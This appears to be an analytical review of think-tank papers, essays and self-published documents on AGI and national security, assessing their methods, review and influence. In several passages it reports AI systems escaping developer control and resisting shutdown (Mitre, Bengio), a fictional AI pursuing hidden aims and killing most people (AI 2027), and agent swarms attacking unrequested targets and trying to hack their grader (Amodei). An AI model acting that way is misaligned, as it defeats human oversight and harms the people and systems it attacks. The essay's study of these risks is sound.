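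AGI might suddenly produce a wonder weapon, a capability that gives its first holder a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is software so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy can't strike back with a cyberattack of its own. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike would destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Even if the cyber version worked, the victim might still have its missiles, so Mitre's example falls well short of ending nuclear deterrence, the possibility Winter-Levy and Lalwani examined.

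The example also assumes that the attacker's AI finds holes faster than the defender's AI can close them. In a June 2025 talk, Mitre added another candidate, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. No such weapon existed yet, according to the Strategic Multilayer Assessment's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) is a programme that connects researchers with the American military.

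AGI might also cause systemic shifts in the balance of power as armed forces adopt it on a large scale. It could favour finding submarines and missile launchers or hiding them, a few accurate weapons or many cheap ones, and central command or commanders who decide for themselves. For this problem, Mitre cites historical evidence from Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adopting a new technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it.

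That evidence fits poorly with the idea of a wonder weapon. If adoption matters most, as Kahl and Mitre argued, Washington should focus on training and procurement, but if a wonder weapon is possible, speed and secrecy matter more. Mitre includes both possibilities because nobody knows which pattern AGI would follow, but a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

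**Weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to non-experts, step by step, how to make a virus or destructive computer code. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, but says that progress in related fields is making the practical work easier too, and that AI systems able to carry out tasks could do some of it. He assumes that a lack of knowledge is a large part of what stops non-experts today. The argument also applies to AI short of AGI. Pavel and colleagues quote OpenAI's own assessment from April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

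**Artificial entities with agency.** An AGI might act independently enough to count as an actor in world politics. Mitre describes a system with advanced programming skills that escapes its developers' control, operates across the internet and makes its own decisions. If its aims differed from its designers' aims, it could do harm that nobody intended, and in the extreme case it would resist being turned off.

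Mitre doesn't explain why a machine would resist, but he cites Senate testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gives the reasoning in a later paper, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. A system can't achieve a long-term goal if somebody switches it off, so staying on helps with almost any goal, including one its owners chose. Bengio adds that no highly reliable technique exists for building an AI guaranteed to be safe. His argument is strongest for systems that pursue distant goals over long periods, and weaker for a program that answers a question and stops.

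Instability is one of the five problems, because the pursuit of AGI could cause a conflict whether or not anyone succeeds. Governments will act on what they believe about a rival's progress and intentions. If one wrongly believes that its rival is about to gain a lasting advantage, it may attack or build up its forces. Mitre compares this to the miscalculations people feared during the Cold War. Of the five problems, this one depends least on the technology, because it requires only that leaders take the prospect of AGI seriously. It is also the closest to what IR scholars have studied for decades.

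In his June talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse, and his own advice illustrates this. In a video accompanying the testimony, he recommends that the government learn what current AI can do, look for military uses, including possible paths to a wonder weapon, and prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. An American search for a wonder weapon would be sensible preparation for the first problem on his list, but would also give China a reason to fear the United States.

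Bengio groups the dangers differently in a paper for a collection on AI and national security, published by the Aspen Strategy Group, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute. He lists adversaries who use AGI, threats to democracy, threats to the rule of law and loss of control. Under the rule of law he includes a company or domestic faction that uses superintelligence to seize power, and he warns that racing to reach AGI before an adversary could increase that danger. Mitre's five problems leave out the possibility that an American government or company becomes the threat. That omission fits his audience, a Senate committee that oversees the armed forces.

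### From a RAND paper to the Senate and a magazine

Mitre appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March 2025, the month after the paper came out. He had spent over a decade at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. He suggested that senators use the paper's five problems to judge how well the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

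Mitre explained in footnotes that the testimony drew on the February paper but was "not a research publication" and gave only his own opinions. The Washington Times (2025) reported on the hearing the next day, opening with the unforeseen weapons that AGI might lead to. It kept "might" when quoting Mitre, but wrote that researchers such as RAND's use "AGI" for a theoretical system that outperforms human abilities, whereas Mitre's definition had also included systems that only match them.

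Specialists then heard the argument at two events. Mitre, Predd and two colleagues discussed it online on 28 May, 64 days after the hearing, according to Harvard Law School's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). The talk for SMA followed on 10 June. Listeners could object at either event, but they could not require changes to the published text.

By 31 July, about four months after the hearing, *Foreign Affairs* had published the essay by Chorev and Predd on its website. The essay focused entirely on preparing for crises, the last of the three recommendations in Mitre's video, rather than condensing the RAND paper. Mitre was not an author. RAND discussed the five problems again on 27 August in *How AGI Could Reshape National Security* (2025), an episode of its podcast Policy Minded.

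Within about half a year, officials and the public could encounter the argument in a report, a hearing, a newspaper, two talks, a magazine and a podcast. In that time, a journal manuscript might still have been waiting for its first referee reports. RAND's internal process was probably the only formal check by specialists on the list of problems.

RAND's website puts the label "Expert Insights" on papers in the series of that name, but also on the testimony and on its notice of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. A text with this label may therefore have been edited by RAND, by a magazine, or by no one.

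### Eight scenarios for a world with AGI

Pavel and colleagues instead reached policymakers with short fictional accounts of how AGI might change the world. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can, a stricter definition than Mitre's. They assume AGI is possible and transformative, and ask which countries would gain or lose power.

One team writing AGI scenarios began by searching Google Scholar and found the subject "highly undertheorized", so they also used statements from companies, independent journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios, then revised them after interviewing 26 people, including leading AI researchers and former policymakers. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their probability. They also wrote down what each scenario depends on, a practice taken from an older RAND technique called assumption-based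 planning, so that officials can watch for "signposts", events that would show an assumption failing.

The scenarios form a grid. One axis is whether AGI development is decentralized, with several actors in a close race, or centralized, with one actor in the lead. The other axis is who benefits.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
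| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The United States comes out ahead in both the coalition scenario and The New '90s. In the coalition scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and defences keep up with attacks. Governments can let the technology spread through their economies while the allies deny advanced chips to their rivals. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. Washington takes direct control of development, needs its allies much less, and leaves its rivals over a year behind. In these scenarios, the case for a government takeover of AGI projects depends heavily on whether AI favours the attacker, which researchers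 can study now.

Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier differ mainly in the cost of AGI. In Cold War 2, AGI stays expensive, and the United States and China build roughly equal systems and compete for influence, while disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea raise the risk of war. In The Wild Frontier, AGI becomes cheap, or theft or open releases spread the models, so criminals and small groups get it too and governments everywhere struggle to cope. The cost of training a capable model is therefore a useful sign of which scenario is more likely.

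In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China leads in using AGI and sells surveillance systems abroad, while disinformation and unemployment preoccupy the United States. The scenario depends at least as much on each country's domestic politics as on who builds AGI.

The scenarios show what would have to be true for each future to happen, but not how likely any of them is. The authors warn that the eight scenarios are not predictions, but readers who see them side by side may still give them equal weight. The authors also note that most of their interviewees were experts in AI, so the scenarios may lean towards technical causes and repeat the experts' blind spots.

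The report makes a stronger claim, that the degree of centralization is "a crucial determinant" of who gains. This claim rests on the interviewees, who regularly named centralization as important, and on the reasoning within each scenario. The grid can't support it, because each of the four outcomes appears in both rows. One of the grid's labels is also doubtful. In The Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI, but the United States and China both evade it and keep funding the work, so development slows without halting.

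Review also seems to have let an old estimate through. To show how much AI could change the labour market, the report cites McKinsey's estimate that AI could automate 400 to 800 million jobs by 2030, but the text doesn't mention that the estimate dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A reviewer might have asked for a newer one. The scenarios don't depend on the figure, but the report's case for urgency draws on it.

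### A stipulation, a forecast and a memo

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The report makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge. It assumes a world where AGI exists or is about to, then applies "informed speculation", drawing on the history of rivalry between the United States and China.

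They justify the report by writing that AGI's effect on this rivalry "has received comparatively less rigorous attention" than other aspects of the technology. Most authors claim to fill a gap, and RAND had been publishing on AGI and geopolitics for well over a year. But CNAS's complaint is about rigour, and the existence of scenarios and perspective papers doesn't refute it. Pavel and colleagues had made a similar complaint about theory after searching the academic literature.

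CNAS adds some rigour of its own. Its report argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military strength, and could fail if the system did nothing valuable or cost more than the alternatives. It traces five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political effects at home. It then covers the choices governments would face while two countries are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it and when both do. These phases might blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives.

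The stipulation causes problems for the report's recommendations. The report wants Washington to run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets there first. The value of both depends on how likely China is to build AGI, and CNAS itself finds that AGI doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. An exercise costs little enough to be worthwhile anyway, but justifying a large espionage programme would require the estimate of likelihood that the report deliberately leaves out.

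RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025, and the authors later posted it on a public archive for research papers. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Between July and November 2025 they reviewed about 300 sources in English, including refereed articles, working papers, government reports and industry analyses, and gave priority to work that was "analytical rather than purely speculative".

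To estimate when AGI might arrive, they combined existing forecasts with a check on whether shortages of computing power, data or better algorithms would block progress. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or perhaps earlier, but with substantial uncertainty. A reader who thinks that data will run out can look up that part of the argument and dispute it. But finding no clear obstacle to AGI doesn't show that present methods will lead to it.

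The European authors also recommend more cautious steps than CNAS does. They say Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models trail the best by 6 to 12 months. Their main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission order another report, on how to prepare for AGI. It would be modelled on the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank.

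The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded, published its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* around the start of 2025. The memo argues for action and has endnotes, but it doesn't describe its methods, reviewers or limitations. SCSP wanted several AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, one of them on a military base near Washington under a general's command. It also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that an enemy had turned against the United States.

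The memo describes all this as affordable but gives no total cost. It treats the contest with China as settled fact and never mentions that several American crash programmes might alarm Beijing. Officials preparing for a new administration may have found the memo easier to use than a 30-page report full of caveats, because each paragraph names something to set up or fund.

The memo's forecast is also weaker than it sounds. SCSP expected "the next level of AGI" within the year, on a scale with several levels of AGI, so the prediction didn't have to mean human-level AI. As evidence, SCSP cited a post from Sam Altman's personal blog and a *Foreign Policy* essay by its own president, Ylli Bajraktari.

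## Strategy documents that authors and companies published themselves

The Altman post that SCSP cited appeared on his own blog. Some of the most widely read arguments about AGI and national security also appeared on websites that the authors or their companies controlled.

### How a self-published text reaches officials

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 on a dedicated website. He also announced it on his blog and offered the whole series as a 165-page PDF. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with him the same day, according to mythos.one. Before the end of the month, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the 50,000-word series in ten points. Aalborg University in Denmark later made parts of the series required reading for a course on AI policy.

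The people who publicized the essay checked it lightly. Axios warned that Aschenbrenner relied on "lots of speculation and projection", then listed his conclusions. He showed drafts to friends before publication and thanks them, along with one person for "publishing help", but names no referee. Most of the people he credits with shaping his ideas worked in AI, and none is known as a scholar of war or deterrence. He lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", or talk among people in San Francisco.

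### What arXiv checks

Authors who want their work to look more academic can post it on arXiv, a free online archive that began in physics and now carries much of the world's AI research. Volunteer specialist moderators check that a submission is scholarly, fits the category the author chose, and doesn't copy heavily from other texts. First-time authors usually need an endorsement from an established author. Papers that pass often appear within days.

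arXiv's moderators don't check whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion or whether the author has missed earlier work. arXiv has no section for international relations, so papers on AGI strategy usually go into the computer science category "Computers and Society", whose moderators may know nothing about deterrence.

In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Many strategy papers could count as position papers. Before this change, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang posted a short version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on arXiv and sent readers to a longer one on their own website. They argue that states will deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

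### "Situational Awareness" step by step

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) makes his case in four steps, each depending on the one before. An international relations specialist could properly referee only the later steps.

| Step | Claim | Who could referee it |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated capability | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Machine-learning researchers and forecasters |
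| Automated AI research | AGI could do ten years' work on algorithms in a year or less | Computer scientists and economists who study innovation |
| Decisive military advantage | A lead of a year or two would defeat any rival, even a nuclear one | IR and military specialists, once they accept the first two steps |
| Government-run project | Washington will take charge by 2027 or 2028 | Specialists in American government; IR specialists on allies and treaties |

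Aschenbrenner starts by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add the same again, for a combined factor of ten each year, or ten thousand over four years. He expects further gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that carries out tasks. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a bright high-school student, and argues that another jump of that size should follow by 2027. Anyone can check the growth in computing power, but the comparison with children is much looser, since a model can pass a school exam and fail at things any pupil can do.

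In the second step, hundreds of millions of AGI systems do AI research. Ten years of progress on algorithms at the usual rate would be five orders of magnitude, and he expects the systems to achieve that in a year or less. This works if a shortage of researchers limits AI progress, but if the shortage is in chips for running experiments, the new researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

The chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* makes the military argument. In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligence produced a century's worth of military invention in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could have the same effect.

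Scholars dispute this reading of the Gulf War, as a referee from security studies would know. Stephen Biddle argued in *International Security* in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the coalition's very low losses, which occurred because the coalition used advanced weapons against badly trained opponents who made serious mistakes. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner addresses that difference by predicting that superintelligence would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, sabotage an arsenal with mouse-sized drones, and build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

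Winter-Levy and Lalwani later examined several of these possibilities in much more detail. Aschenbrenner's evidence is thin. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. The remaining three, if nuclear, could have destroyed three cities. Thousands of interceptors per missile would answer this objection, but building them would require the rapid growth in robot factories that he expects superintelligence to bring. International relations specialists can assess how a perfect missile defence would affect deterrence, but not whether anyone could build one by 2030.

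He also dismisses treaties between the United States and China because he thinks either side could break out and race to superintelligence, and he asks how well climate treaties have worked. His preferred model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he credits to American leadership. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when each had enough weapons to destroy the other, so the example supports cooperation between rivals at least as well as dominance.

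*IV. The Project* covers the last step. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to react to AGI as it reacted to Covid in March 2020, slowly at first and then suddenly. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He doubts this would mean outright nationalization and thinks the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. Allies would join a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects.

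He calls his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but he also argues in the chapter that the government project is "the only sane one" among the options. The two claims support each other, because officials who believe the project is coming anyway have less reason to ask whether it is wise.

### Objections from international relations

Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism". Readers with a background in international relations soon objected that governments commit only part of their strength to most wars. The United States had far better weapons and an economy more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, but in 2021 it withdrew and the Taliban returned to power. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would make victory so easy that a limited commitment would be enough. That may be true of destroying an army, but it is much less clear for governing a hostile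 country.

The critics also drew on securitization theory, which holds that issues become matters of national security because influential people succeed in presenting them that way. On this view the government project isn't inevitable, and an essay that says it is may help bring it about. The critics doubted that an American monopoly would bring stability. International relations scholars have argued for decades about whether a world with one dominant power is stable, and many expect other states to unite against that power. A policy built on dominance could therefore push China into the crash programme that Aschenbrenner fears.

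### How the forecasts have held up

Because Aschenbrenner gave dates, readers can check some of his forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post from 2026, finds that investment in AI has exceeded his projections. It judges him wrong to expect that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and the government project were still unresolved. Another forum post, *How did Leopold do*, finds Chinese companies more competitive than they were in 2024 but little sign of the huge state-led effort he predicted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, also considers his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. His forecasts have therefore done best on subjects that an international relations specialist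 could not have refereed.

They are also the parts that matter to his business. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says it was because he sought outside comments on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, and Aalborg University reports that the fund came to manage over $1.5 billion. The fund shows he was willing to bet on his forecast, but it also means he gains when readers believe the forecast and buy shares in the same companies.

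### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The recommendation, made five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, resembles his fourth step.

The wording of the recommendation doesn't mention him or any other author, and the order of the two texts doesn't show that one caused the other. A footnote, testimony at a hearing or a commissioner's own account would be better evidence. Both texts could also plausibly have drawn on earlier discussions in Silicon Valley, where, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people had talked about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner made the idea widely known.

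In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the recommendation as a sign that the case for racing was gaining influence in American politics, though they say it had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

### A reply that accepts the assumptions

Corin Katzke, who works at Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, and Gideon Futerman, who was at Oxford, dated their paper December 2024 and posted it on arXiv the next month. They grant the two assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should not want to race.

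If superintelligence would leave a rival unable to defend itself, the rival has reason to stop the project by force. A state can escape that danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if it keeps the project secret, or if the rivals think they can win. The first contradicts the assumption that rivals understand the stakes. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project, and rivals will think they can win only if the race is close enough that victory is uncertain. A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

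Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains more by racing while the other holds back than from mutual restraint, so each side races whatever it expects the other to do. In a trust dilemma, a state gains more from mutual restraint, so each side races only if it expects the other to. Inspection can then solve the problem, because neither side wants to cheat once it knows that the other isn't cheating.

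The argument depends on R being greater than T. A government that thought it could build superintelligence quickly, keep control of it and avoid attack would rank T above R, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but this may also be harder than they expect, because today's most advanced general models are commercial products, and companies train them in the same data centres that serve their customers.

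Their paper draws more on IR scholarship than Aschenbrenner's essay does. They take their model of state behaviour from an article by Robert Jervis in *International Security* and cite a statistical study of arms races in the *Journal of Peace Research*.

### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* on a website in April 2025. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. Lifland is a forecaster, and Alexander is a well-known blogger who rewrote the text to make it livelier. Their non-profit, the AI Futures Project, depends on donors who take the danger of AGI seriously.

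They wrote the scenario in stages, each time asking what would most plausibly happen next, and repeatedly scrapped drafts. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and published separate forecasts of computing power, AI research and other inputs.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China gathers its best researchers and most of its new chips at one site, and early in 2027 its spies steal an OpenBrain model. Washington tightens its control of the company while Chinese leaders consider whether to attack Taiwan or American data centres. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is pursuing its own aims, and a small committee must decide whether to use it anyway. In one ending, the committee uses the system, the American and Chinese systems reach a sham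 peace agreement, and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and regains control, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

The detail makes the story persuasive, but each added detail also makes it less likely. A story that needs ten events in a row, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. An international relations specialist could usefully have asked whether Beijing would centralize so late, or whether the two governments would talk earlier. The published forecasts of technical inputs are of little use in answering either question.

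In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, a change forecast for two years ahead would take about three. This was a self-assessment, though the team deserves credit for publishing a result that went partly against it. The team could not yet grade the main geopolitical events, the theft and the crisis, because the story sets them in 2027.

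Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast shortly before. Vance's remark isn't evidence that the document changed any policy.

### OpenAI's paper on international security

Companies make and sell the technology they write about, and they can get interviews that an independent author might not. Pruet, Makanju and two colleagues (2026), who all work for OpenAI, thank 18 people in *AI and International Security* for speaking to them. Eleven are former American officials, including H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, and Colin Kahl. Four work at the Los Alamos and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories, and one is OpenAI's chief economist. Ten people read the manuscript, nine from OpenAI and one from SCSP.

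The interviewees were well qualified to criticize the paper, but Pruet and colleagues didn't have to answer their objections, as they would have had to answer referees. They also don't explain how they chose the interviewees or what they asked. They quote some interviewees by name. Like Kahl and Mitre, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, stressed adoption, and he compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

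Pruet and colleagues examine how AI could change deterrence, the resources that make a country powerful, and a government's ability to understand its rivals. They avoid predicting when AGI will come. In one illustration, AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030, giving navies a century's worth of progress by 2040. That would matter most for missile submarines, which the United States is still building and expects to rely on for decades.

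They also propose two measures that governments could track. National inference compute would be the rate at which a country can produce useful AI output at a given quality. Compute mobilization latency would be the time between deciding to use computing power for a national purpose and having it available. A country with many scattered data centres could have high inference compute but be slow to mobilize it.

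The paper argues that a country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's AI projects if AI improves gradually, but much more reason if it improves in a sudden jump. Alongside RAND's volume on the AGI race, it cites *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* among "widely-cited works" on how small leads could become decisive, but it doesn't assess whether either is right.

Pruet and colleagues argue that governments can't plan until AI laboratories reduce the technical uncertainty. This conclusion suits OpenAI because it gives the company a permanent place in national security planning, but it may still be true, since outsiders can't test unreleased models. The paper is less careful about timing. Pruet and colleagues first accept that experts reasonably disagree about whether some breakthroughs are possible at all with current methods, but near the end they write that much of the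 dispute about more capable AI is now over whether it will arrive in two years or ten.

### Amodei's essay on pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that the whole industry, including his own company Anthropic, improve its models more slowly. Pruet and colleagues proposed nothing that would slow OpenAI down. One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

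He argued that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be useful. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

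Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not end the companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. An IR specialist would probably question the second claim. If the best Chinese models trail by three to six months, a slowdown of a year or two could erase the lead unless China slowed down too or export controls held it back. Amodei relies on both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing may not accept an offer that asks it to slow down and leaves the controls in place.

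The essay spread quickly without an editor, but not always accurately. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would adopt the first step, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". It also described the Hugging Face attack as the misbehaviour of a single agent in a joint project between the two companies, which is quite different from what Amodei wrote. In his newsletter, Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

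Amodei's interest is harder to judge than Aschenbrenner's. Outlook India noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, an early stage of selling shares to the public, and Alberto reported that some readers took the essay for marketing. A warning that a company's products are becoming dangerously powerful can impress investors, and limits on progress could protect the leading companies. But the essay's first step lets outsiders report on Anthropic's own failures, which an advertisement wouldn't normally do.

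In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. On 2 December the newsletter writer TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. He added that a company must race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Amodei acknowledges part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he judges that his own company's record justifies the strategy.

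## IR scholars who wrote about AGI outside the journals

Hardly anyone who wrote the best-known self-published documents specialized in war or deterrence. By September 2025, though, several established IR scholars had written about AGI at the invitation of two institutes. Their papers appeared without anonymous peer review.

RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for global affairs, released their joint volume by Sarah Kreps and colleagues on 24 September 2025. Four of its six contributors had university posts: Kreps at Cornell, James Fearon at Stanford, Jane Vaynman at Johns Hopkins and Tristan Volpe at the Naval Postgraduate School. The other two were Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, and Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote on preventing attacks against AGI projects. In November Perry World House added several shorter essays.

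### What the editors asked for and what they changed

Five editors, including Mitre and Predd of RAND and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. According to their note to the introduction, they did not ask authors to use a particular definition of AGI, racing or stability. They formatted and lightly edited the papers, which "are otherwise presented as submitted".

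The volume also includes RAND's usual statement that its research publications go through a "robust and exacting quality-assurance process", which is hard to reconcile with the other notice. The editors thank five people for their support but don't call any of them a reviewer, whereas Pavel and colleagues had named two reviewers. Colleagues may have read the papers and sent comments, but the note suggests that nobody required an author to rework an argument.

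Light editing allowed the volume to be published quickly. Kreps cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Vaynman and Volpe cite a news report dated 14 July, about ten weeks before publication. The light editing also left authors free to disagree with the people who had commissioned them. Fearon concludes that two of the five national security problems on Mitre and Predd's list, wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an arms race or an attack. Two days after the volume came out, Horowitz published a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Lauren Kahn called "The Cost of the AGI Delusion".

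Leaving the definition open had a price, because the authors were not all writing about the same technology.

| Paper | What the author means by AGI | When it might arrive | Pages | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans by itself across many fields | In 15 to 30 years | 4 | 4 |
| Brundage | Avoids relying on the term; expects AI to beat people at almost every valuable computer task | By the end of 2027 | 11 | 21 |
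| Fearon | Anything from today's models to superintelligence | The argument hardly depends on it | 12 | 28 |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s | 11 | 29 |

### Fearon: why a lead in AGI would not defeat nuclear weapons

Fearon disputes the claim on which Aschenbrenner's military argument depends, that superintelligence would let a state defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. He draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons made it possible to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet Washington can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons.

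Fearon compares major conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he thinks a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, so growing very rich through AGI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

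AGI could undermine nuclear deterrence only by making a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible. Fearon objects that thousands of steps in such a strike would have to go right and that nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. He therefore doubts that any system, however intelligent, could give a president a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

The rival could also make the problem harder by building decoys, moving launchers at random and cutting its nuclear control systems off from outside networks. If AGI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim. A perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough either, since a determined state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities,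 as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Someone who believes in superintelligence can always reply that it would find a way around each of these measures. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, no policy could protect anyone, and racing to get it makes little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He therefore looks for limits on what AGI could do. It couldn't foresee a decision that a general made by tossing a coin in private. It couldn't predict whether a particular war would escalate, because the outcome depends on too many things that nobody can observe. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests.

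Winter-Levy and Lalwani judged sonar, drones and satellites one by one, whereas Fearon's point about testing would apply even to inventions that nobody can yet describe. His countermeasures are more exposed to a sudden advance. Moving submarines to a lake or building thousands of decoys takes time, so a rival that got far ahead in secret might act before the defender was ready. The rival would still be acting on an untested plan, so Fearon's point about testing holds even if the defender has no warning.

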